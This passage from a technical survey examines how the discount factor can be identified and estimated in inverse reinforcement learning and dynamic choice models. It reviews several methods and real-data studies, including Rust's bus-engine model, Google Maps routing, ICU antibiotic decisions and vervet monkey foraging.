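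Abbring and Daljord's condition is a general form of this comparison. The learner has to know the difference between the immediate rewards of two choices made in different states. Let a₀ be an action whose reward is zero everywhere, and suppose that action a has the same reward in states s₁ and s₂. Then, with λ = 1,

L(s₁) − L(s₂) = γ [D(s₁) − D(s₂)] (I − γP₀)⁻¹ m

L(s) is the log-odds of a over a₀. D(s) is the row of differences between the transition probabilities under a and under a₀, P₀ is the transition table under a₀, and m(s) = −log π(a₀|s). Everything except γ can be obtained from the record.

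Several values of γ can solve this equation because γ also appears inside the inverse matrix, which equals I + γP₀ + γ²P₀² + …. This makes the right-hand side a curve that can rise and fall as γ grows, as in the earlier example, where both 0.34 and 0.95 fit. Abbring and Daljord prove that the number of solutions is finite if values near 1 are excluded. In the bus example, a₀ is replacement, which leads to a new engine from every state. All the terms after I therefore cancel, leaving a straight line with one solution. The same holds for other renewal problems and those where the expert decides when to stop.

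Magnac and Thesmar's older condition always gives a single γ. But the quantity it requires to be equal in the two states already includes discounted future rewards, so it is hard to say when the condition holds. Abbring and Daljord find that applied studies often cite this result when their argument is about immediate rewards. Abbring and Daljord's own condition fits those arguments better. In Chevalier and Goolsbee's 2009 study of textbooks, for example, the expected resale price affects what a student gets later but not the value of using the book now.

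Some violations of the condition are visible in the estimate. If the company replaced only 1% of new engines, the calculation would give γ = 1.49, so at least one assumption would have to be false. Smaller violations are harder to detect. If a one-month-old engine costs 0.2 more to run than a new one, the original rates imply a γ of 0.79, not 0.91. The estimate is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 decisions at each age, its standard error would be about 0.17.

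Pooling records from companies with different rewards causes another problem. Companies that rarely replace engines own more of the old engines, so comparing engines of different ages partly means comparing different companies. Under the model, a company's past choices don't help predict its next one once the engine's age is known, so the learner can test for this problem by checking whether they do.

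The estimate also relies on the softmax formula. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that every γ from 0 to 1 remains possible if the distribution of the private shocks is almost unrestricted.

### Several experts who share a reward

The two-expert theorem of Cao and colleagues assumes that both discount factors are known. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) try to infer them in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They assume that all experts have the same reward and face the same transitions, and that the reward depends only on the state an expert reaches.

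A formula in their appendix helps to explain why this might work. Let r be the true reward, and let γ_k and V_k be the discount factor and value function of expert k. If the learner assumes γ′_k instead, the reward

r + (γ_k − γ′_k)V_k

explains that expert's choices perfectly. To explain several experts with one reward, the learner needs the added terms (γ_k − γ′_k)V_k to be the same for all of them, up to a constant. Experts with different horizons usually have value functions of different shapes, so the terms can match only if they are all zero, which means that every discount factor is right. This argument assumes that each expert's choices leave no other freedom in the reward, which can fail when the experts have few real choices.

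#### Two algorithms

The first algorithm, MPLP-IRL, extends Ng and Russell's linear program and is for experts who always take the best action. Adding up every expert's margins over the alternative actions doesn't work. In one test, doing so gave three experts discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, although the last two behaved differently.

Yao and colleagues therefore use two linear programs for each candidate set of discount factors. The first finds the states and actions where some shared reward can make an expert's choice strictly better than the alternative. The second finds the reward that maximises the smallest of these advantages minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. Bayesian optimisation then searches for the discount factors with the highest score, using a statistical model fitted to the scores so far to decide which to try next.

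The score is a rule for choosing among explanations that all fit, so it doesn't measure how probable a discount factor is. Deterministic experts wouldn't reveal an exact γ even if the reward were known, because each policy stays optimal over a range of γ values. At least four of the nine discount factors that MPLP-IRL learned were outside the correct ranges.

The second algorithm, MPMCE-IRL, is for softmax experts and linear rewards. For each candidate set of discount factors, it searches for one set of reward weights that reproduces every expert's feature expectations. If the mismatch is within a tolerance, the candidate's score is the total discounted entropy of the policies. Otherwise, the score is minus the mismatch.

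Yao and colleagues prove that maximising a discounted likelihood could miss the right answer. Lowering γ gives later decisions less weight in such a likelihood, so a worse model can get a higher total. For example, suppose a doctor picks the better of two actions 80% of the time. An exact model of the doctor has an average log-probability of −0.50 per decision, which adds up to −5.0 over an endless record at γ = 0.9. A model that gives each action a 50% chance averages −0.69 per decision, but its total at γ = 0.5 is only −1.4. An ordinary likelihood avoids this problem because it doesn't discount later decisions.

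#### What the experiments found

One test used a grid world with a reward of 2 in the bottom left corner and 20 in the bottom right. Reaching either reward ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of -2. The softmax experts had discount factors of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.9. In the version with deterministic experts, the most short-sighted expert went to the closer reward, and the most far-sighted one always went to the reward of 20. A second grid had a reward of 20 near a cliff, and falling off gave a reward of -10.

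The third test, the toy domain, had four states and three actions available at the start. One action usually led straight to a final reward of 10. The other two could also collect a reward on the way there, 6 for one and 7 for the other. The action with the reward of 7 failed more often, so it was worth choosing only for a patient expert.

Yao and colleagues searched all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In all three domains, a shared reward that reproduced three experts' policies existed only at the true discount factors. With only two experts in the toy domain, such a reward existed for every pair of different discount factors. When they tried these rewards in new environments with random transitions and discount factors, about 40% led to policies that lost more than half of the achievable value.

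You would expect the two-expert result from counting the unknowns. Experts in the toy domain have a real choice only at the start, so each policy gives two independent numbers. Two experts give four numbers, so four rewards can be fitted to them at almost any pair of discount factors.

The same count casts doubt on the three-expert result in that domain. Three experts supply six numbers, but the learner must find four rewards and three discount factors, so a curve of discount factors should fit exactly. A search in steps of 0.01 would nearly always miss this curve, except at the true values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, which are among the values searched. The result is more convincing in the two grid worlds, where experts choose among four moves in most squares.

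Rawat and Rust summarise the paper by Yao and colleagues as showing that both rewards and discount factors can be identified from experts with different horizons. Yao and colleagues are more cautious and leave the general conditions for this to future work. Their softmax algorithm recovered the order of the discount factors but mostly not their values.

| Domain | True discount factors | Learned by MPMCE-IRL |
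|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Small and large reward | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

(Their comparison of true and learned values lists the first expert in the second row as 0, while their description of the experiment gives 0.1.)

None of the learned discount factors is below the true one, probably because total discounted entropy rises with γ, so the algorithm tends to select higher values among candidates within the tolerance. These errors matter when the goal is to recover the reward weights. In the treatment example, learning a γ of 0.62 when the true value is 0.45 would make the learner understate the relative weight of a benefit five steps away by a factor of five.

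The learned rewards still transferred well in most cases. On average, policies based on them lost at most 4% of the achievable value in new environments, except for MPMCE-IRL in the toy domain, where they lost 21%. A user who wants to know which doctors are more short-sighted may also need only the right order.

#### When the experts want different things

Yao and colleagues leave the case of experts with different rewards to future work. A learner that wrongly assumes a shared reward can mistake a difference in reward weights for a difference in discount factors. Suppose two doctors both have γ_E = 0.9, but the first has weights of 0.6 on the benefit and 0.4 on side effects, and the second has 0.7 and 0.3. If the benefit arrives after five steps, a learner that gives the second doctor the first one's weights needs γ = 0.97 to explain the second doctor's choices. It would infer that the second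 doctor plans about 30 steps ahead instead of 10.

Choices at another delay could expose the mistake. With λ = 0.1 and a benefit after one step, the second doctor would treat 96% of the time, while the learner would predict 86%. More generally, if the learner wrongly assumes that experts share a reward, and the experts choose in many states, usually no discount factors will fit their choices exactly. An algorithm that accepts approximate fits could still fail to detect the false assumption.

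### Maximum likelihood over the weights and γ

A single expert may be enough to estimate γ together with the reward if the reward has only a few weights. Rawat and Rust note that econometricians sometimes estimate γ along with the other parameters of the likelihood. Abbring and Daljord cite a 2018 proof by Komarova and colleagues that γ can be identifiable when the reward has a known functional form.

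Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, bring this idea to maximum entropy IRL. Their model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)). The learner starts from random values of w and γ and improves both by gradient steps. The step for w compares the discounted feature totals of the expert and the model, as before. Apart from a term that keeps γ between 0 and 1, the step for γ is proportional to

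E_expert[ Σ tγ^(t−1) w·φ(s_t) ] − E_model[ Σ tγ^(t−1) w·φ(s_t) ]

The factor t gives later rewards more influence, so γ rises when the expert collects more late reward than the model predicts.

They tested the method on simulated experts with known discount factors.

| Environment | True γ | Estimated γ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, 150 trajectories | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5 × 5 grid, 240 trajectories | 0.80 | 0.80 |
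| Mountain car, 400 states | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mountain car, 400 states | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Objectworld, 121 states | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Objectworld, 121 states | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Giwa and Lee generally report errors of up to 0.02 in the discount factor when few states had rewards and up to 0.03 when many did. These estimates are much more accurate than those of Yao and colleagues, but Giwa and Lee show only some of their runs and give no standard errors. An error of 0.03 is more serious for a patient expert, since discount factors of 0.95 and 0.98 correspond to planning horizons of 20 and 50 steps.

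The accuracy is a little surprising because the experts followed optimal policies, whereas choices in this trajectory model become noisier at every step. With real experts, the estimated γ could partly reflect how the noise in their choices changes over time.

The log-likelihood isn't always concave in the reward and discount factor together when rewards aren't negative, although Giwa and Lee argue that it is. If it were, gradient steps couldn't get stuck below the highest point. For a counterexample, suppose an expert can either collect a reward of w after one step or get nothing, and takes the reward 73% of the time. The likelihood depends only on γw and is highest when γw = 1, so γ = 0.5 with w = 2 fits exactly as well as γ = 0.9 with w = 1.11. Halfway between these two points, γw is 1.09 and the fit is worse, which can't happen if the function is concave.

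They acknowledge that different combinations of parameters can give the same likelihood, and suggest that sparse rewards reduce the problem, but the reward in this example is already as sparse as possible. A choice involving a different delay would help, because the likelihood would then also depend on a product such as γ²w.

Maximum likelihood also selects the γ that best predicts the recorded choices. That value is an estimate of γ_E only if the model is right and the likelihood has a single peak. A useful check is to fix γ at many values, refit the weights at each, and plot the likelihoods. If the curve is nearly flat from 0.5 to 0.99, all values in that range predict about equally well, and the recorded choices can't determine which one the expert uses.

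The method assumes that all trajectories come from one expert. Giwa and Lee didn't test it on a mixture of experts with different rewards, where a single γ and set of weights might not describe any of them.

### Discounting that isn't exponential

If the expert is present-biased, a learner has to estimate the extra factor β as well as γ and the reward. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend the condition on immediate rewards to this case. They assume a sophisticated expert, whose action value is

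Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + βγ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here v discounts later rewards by γ alone, but it is based on the present-biased choices the expert expects to make. Each comparison with equal immediate rewards gives one equation in β and γ, so the learner needs at least two comparisons. Abbring and colleagues show that two such equations have a finite number of solutions, each with its own reward. The upper bound on that number depends on the number of periods or states.

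Even when there is only one solution, β and γ are hard to estimate separately, because different pairs of values can discount rewards almost equally. For example, an expert with β = 0.70 and γ = 0.95 and another with β = 0.74 and γ = 0.90 both value a reward one step away at about 0.67 of its immediate worth. They value a reward two steps away at 0.63 and 0.60, so the learner has to tell them apart by a gap of about 5%. In simulations of a three-period problem, the product βγ could be estimated precisely, but β and γ individually could not.

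Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals instead. In an example from Richard Thaler, people prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. If q is the value of one apple divided by the value of two, the first preference implies βγ < q and the second implies q < γ. Together they imply β < 1, whatever q is.

A sophisticated expert may also pay to restrict its own future choices, for example by locking up savings. This would be direct evidence of present bias, but Abbring and colleagues know of no dynamic choice model that formally uses it to identify the discount function.

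Different assumptions about an expert's foresight require different methods. Abbring and colleagues' approach doesn't readily extend to naive experts. They cite a proof by Mahajan and colleagues for partly naive experts in a three-period problem. In a 2015 study of mammography decisions, Fang and Wang claimed a more general result, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that its main proof was incorrect.

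A learner also doesn't have to assume a formula for the discount function. According to Abbring and colleagues, Daljord and co-authors proved in 2019 that choices can identify a separate discount for each delay when one of the actions ends the problem. In the IRL literature, Skalse and Abate list three earlier papers that model hyperbolic discounting and note that none proves which rewards the choices identify.

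Pooling experts with different discount factors can make exponential discounting look like present bias. Suppose half the experts have γ = 0.5 and half have γ = 0.99. Their average valuation of a reward falls by about 25% if it moves from now to the next step, but by only 1% if it moves from ten steps away to eleven. A single discount function fitted to the whole group could therefore show present bias, although no individual expert has it. Fitting each expert separately avoids this mistake, but requires enough of each expert's choices at several delays.

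## Demonstrations from real experts

Nobody knows the true reward weights of real doctors, drivers or animals, so researchers can check only whether a recovered policy predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, and whether the weights fit what else they know about the expert. Most studies also fix the discount factor in advance, as van der Laan and colleagues still did in 2026.

### Antibiotics in intensive care

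Bica and colleagues applied counterfactual IRL to the records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics, with γ set to 0.99. Temperature had the largest learned weight, followed by white-cell count. The learned policy matched the doctors' decisions 83.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% for MB(h), 75.3% for DSFN(h), 73.5% for DSFN and 70.1% for MB(x).

Those figures are hard to interpret without a simple baseline. Antibiotic courses last for days, so a rule that repeats the previous decision is wrong only when a doctor starts or stops a course. For a patient with ten recorded decisions, including one start and one stop, that rule would score 80%. Bica and colleagues compare only the five learners, so we can't tell how far 83.4% is above the rule's score on their data.

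They also point out that the two largest weights fit medical guidelines. Fever and a high white-cell count are among the few signs of a body-wide inflammatory response, and doctors often stop antibiotics when both return to normal. This is good evidence that the learner found measurements that drive the decisions. But guidelines describe a policy for when to treat, and many rewards lead to the same policy. An ordinary regression of antibiotic use on patient measurements might well have picked out the same two measurements.

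The weights also imply something stronger, that doctors give antibiotics in order to lower temperature. A reward based mostly on lowering temperature would predict that doctors often accept paracetamol as a substitute, since it lowers a fever without treating the infection. They don't, because they see a fever mainly as a sign of something else. Testing the reward on held-out antibiotic decisions can't reveal this error, because the fever and the infection usually improve together in those records.

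A lower γ could have changed the ranking. Suppose antibiotics lower the temperature two steps before the white-cell count, and the learned weights at γ = 0.99 are 0.4 for temperature and 0.3 for the white-cell count. If each effect came at a single delay, refitting the same choices at γ = 0.5 would multiply the white-cell count's weight relative to temperature's by (0.99/0.5)², or about 3.9, and put it well ahead. At γ = 0.9 the factor would be only 1.2, and temperature would stay first. If the white-cell count responded first, a lower γ would instead increase temperature's lead.

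Bica and colleagues report results for these patients only at γ = 0.99. Refitting to the same records at several discount factors would show whether the ranking stays the same. Agreement might hardly change even if the weights did, as in the treatment example.

### Route choice in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, don't discount rewards. Their states are about 200 million road segments, their actions are turns, and every segment has a negative reward until the driver reaches the destination. Because trips end, the total reward is finite without a discount factor.

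Discounting would make a driver prefer circling forever to completing some long trips. With γ = 0.99, a trip of 100 segments that cost 1 each has a discounted cost of 63, while circling forever on quiet streets that cost 0.5 each has a discounted cost of 50. The result would also depend on how the map divides roads into segments. To save memory, Barnes and colleagues merge segments that have no turn between them, which would change the discounting of every later segment of the route.

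Their method does have a planning horizon, H, but it limits something other than foresight. For each trial reward, the learner

1. finds the best total reward from every segment to the destination, using a standard shortest-path algorithm;
2. starts from those values and applies the softmax value equation H times;
3. predicts a driver who makes softmax choices for H steps and then follows the best route exactly.

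A traffic jam far beyond the horizon still affects the first turn, because the values in step 1 include it. H only sets how long the predicted driver remains noisy. Noisy steps take a lot of computation, so a smaller H reduces computing time. Barnes and colleagues contrast this with a 2015 method that ignores all rewards beyond its horizon, which is much closer to lowering γ.

The table shows how often the predicted route exactly matched the real one in selected metropolitan areas. All four methods use the same form of reward.

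| Noisy steps | Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Margin method | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| 1 | Bayesian IRL | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| H, chosen by the user | Barnes and colleagues' method | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Unlimited | Maximum entropy | 50.1% | 54.9% |

Most of the gain over the margin method comes with the first noisy step. All four methods count the whole trip, so the comparison doesn't show how far ahead drivers look.

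The published improvement of 16–24% is a relative rise in exact matches. The 24% is for two-wheelers, for which worldwide data were unavailable. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% with hand-designed costs to 49.6%, or about seven percentage points. A second score, the road shared by the two routes divided by the road in either of them, rose from 69.1% to 72.1%.

Counting exact matches can also favour a model that describes drivers badly. With maximum entropy IRL in the metropolitan areas, a sparse linear reward matched 49.2% of driving routes and a neural-network reward matched 45.4%. But the average negative log-probability of the real routes, where lower is better, was 26.7 for the linear reward and 3.7 for the network. When the linear reward failed to match a route, it gave the route the driver took a probability close to zero.

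None of these scores measures whether the reward describes what travellers want. Rawat and Rust report 360 million parameters, more than the map has segments, so nobody could read a trade-off between time and hills directly from the parameters. The 110 million trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so the learned reward may partly reflect the app's earlier suggestions.

Barnes and colleagues learned a reward instead of copying drivers' turns because a copied policy needs separate turn probabilities for every destination, while the same reward works for all of them. Google can compute the reward of each road segment in advance, then use a fast search to find the route.

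### Vervet monkeys

Zheng estimated the discount factor and the reward weights together, using records of wild vervet monkeys from an experiment by Arseneau-Robar and colleagues. Five platforms stood in a pentagon with sides of 5 metres. One held half a banana and the other four held three corn kernels each. Zheng's reward has one weight for food and another for the distance walked. A banana counts as 1 and the corn on a platform as 0.05. Zheng used Giwa and Lee's method, with corrections to their gradients.

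In 753 trials where a monkey foraged alone, the estimated γ was between 0.96 and 0.99 per move, whatever the starting platform. Zheng concludes that monkeys foraging alone are farsighted. The fitted policies usually went around the pentagon in order, as the real monkeys did.

The evidence for farsightedness comes largely from when a monkey collects the banana. Suppose it starts next to the banana. Going one way around, it gets the banana on the first move, and going the other way it gets the banana on the fourth. Both routes are 20 metres long, so the difference in discounted reward is

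0.95·w·(1 − γ³)

where w is the food weight. Zheng's fitted policy for this starting point goes to the banana first with probability 0.56 and takes the opposite direction with probability 0.43, a difference in log-odds of about 0.3. The fitted values, w = 10.6 and γ = 0.99, give 0.3 in the formula. So do w = 1.2 and γ = 0.9. A monkey that cares less about food and discounts more steeply would show almost the same preference.

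Comparing starting points hardly helps to estimate γ. From the platform one further away, the monkey gets the banana on the second or third move, and the difference in value is 0.95·w·(γ − γ²). Dividing the earlier expression by this one removes w and leaves 1 + γ + 1/γ, which is 3.00 at γ = 0.99 and 3.01 at γ = 0.9. The comparison could rule out a very low γ, but a trial of four moves is too short to distinguish a planning horizon of 10 moves from one of 100.

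The starting values of the search may therefore have determined the result. Zheng drew the initial food weight from between 10 and 11, and every fitted food weight is still in that range. Zheng also plotted the likelihood against γ and found a peak near 0.98 for one starting platform, but kept the weights fixed instead of refitting them at each γ, so the peak may not be real.

Also surprisingly, the recovered reward for walking to the nearest corn is about −3.9, which would suggest that the monkeys prefer not to do it. Zheng suggests that this may be because the model has no action for leaving. Every trial ends with all the food gone, so the data record the order in which monkeys visit platforms but never a choice between corn and nothing.

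Zheng also studied 126 trials with two monkeys, one dominant and one subordinate. In these trials, the estimated γ depended on how the model represented the rival.

| How the model predicts the rival | γ, dominant | γ, subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| From observed moves | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| As a monkey that doesn't reason about others | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| As a monkey that reasons one step about others | 0.99 | 0.65 |

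For the dominant monkey, the planning horizon ranges from about 5 to 100 moves. For the subordinate in the first two rows, the likelihood is highest at γ = 0.01, so the search had stopped well short of the best fit. The subordinate has the lower γ in every row. Zheng attributes this to the subordinate concentrating on the present because the dominant monkey may take whatever is left.

The problem with that explanation is that the model already includes the rival's moves, and hence the risk of losing food, so a low γ would have to reflect something beyond that risk. Zheng left aggression out of the model, and a subordinate that expects to be attacked near the banana would also stay where it is. The held-out trials suggest that the model is missing something, because the fitted policies collected more food than the monkeys did, by 0.7 to 0.9 on a scale where a banana counts as 1.

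### Bus engines

Econometricians have worked on this problem with real data since 1987, when Rust published *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, a study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust's model has a replacement cost and a maintenance cost that rises with mileage, and Rust estimated both with the nested fixed-point algorithm. These are the results for all 8,156 monthly observations at two discount factors, in units of the private shocks.

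| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Rise in maintenance cost with mileage | 2.6 | 70.3 |
| Log-likelihood | −6,055.3 | −6,061.6 |

The maintenance weight is 27 times as large at γ = 0. A manager who ignores the future replaces an engine only to avoid this month's maintenance bill, so the bill has to climb steeply to explain any replacements. The error is in the same direction as in the treatment example.

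We can convert these weights into dollars using the cost of replacing an engine, which averaged $9,499 for the newer buses. Rust calculates that at γ = 0.9999 a bus with 300,000 miles costs $225 a month more to maintain than one with a new engine. The same calculation at γ = 0 gives about $7,500 a month. Rust rejects a γ of 0 partly because the maintenance costs it implies are implausible, a check that doesn't depend on how well the model predicts replacements.

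Changing γ to 0.98 (a planning horizon of 50 months) or 0.999999 (a million months) barely altered the likelihood or the two costs. For this reason, Rust couldn't estimate γ precisely. A higher replacement cost and a lower γ both postpone replacement, so their effects are hard to separate. When Rust let the algorithm choose γ, it tended towards 1, which might be a rounding problem or might mean that Zurcher was minimising long-run average cost.

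Other decisions are more sensitive to γ, as the data on sick workers showed.

#### Was Zurcher looking ahead?

Rust concluded that the data clearly reject γ = 0. The p-value is about 0.0004 for all buses together, but 0.03 for the newer buses alone and 0.053 for the 1975 buses alone. The pooled result is also the least trustworthy. The model assumes that, at a given mileage, past replacements don't help predict the next one. The 1975 buses passed Rust's test of this assumption, but the pooled data failed badly, probably because the buses differ in ways the model omits.

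Ferrall (*Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, 2021) rebuilt the data from the original files and found ten monthly observations of the 1975 buses in a different mileage category. This raised the p-value from 0.053 to 0.078. The published version (2023) covers all six of Rust's main tests and reports p-values essentially the same as the originals.

The assumed shape of the maintenance cost matters more than how the data are coded. Rust fitted several shapes to the pooled data at both discount factors and obtained these log-likelihoods for the replacement decisions.

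| Maintenance cost as a function of mileage | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 | Advantage of γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −300.3 | −306.6 | 6.4 |
| Square root | −299.3 | −302.7 | 3.4 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 | 1.4 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 | −0.1 |
| Any function | −261.6 | −261.6 | 0 |

The evidence for foresight weakens as the cost function becomes more flexible, and disappears when the cost can take any value at each mileage. This is the earlier identifiability result showing up in real data, since a flexible cost curve can reproduce the effect of looking ahead in a way that a straight line can't. The p-value of 0.0004 is therefore a valid test of γ = 0 only if maintenance costs rise linearly with mileage.

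Rust consulted Zurcher, the expert, to choose a shape. Zurcher looked at the replacement rates the models implied and picked the linear and square-root versions, where the rate levels off at 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles. Rust could hardly have made this choice from the records, which contain few buses with such high mileage. He fixed γ for a similar reason, since researchers often know a good deal about a firm's discount factor from outside the data.

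The two discount factors also lead to different forecasts. Rust calculated how many engines the company would buy at other prices. Both models predict the same number at the price the company had paid, but the model with γ = 0 predicts a much stronger response to a price change. The price had varied little, so the company's records contained almost no evidence about which forecast was right.
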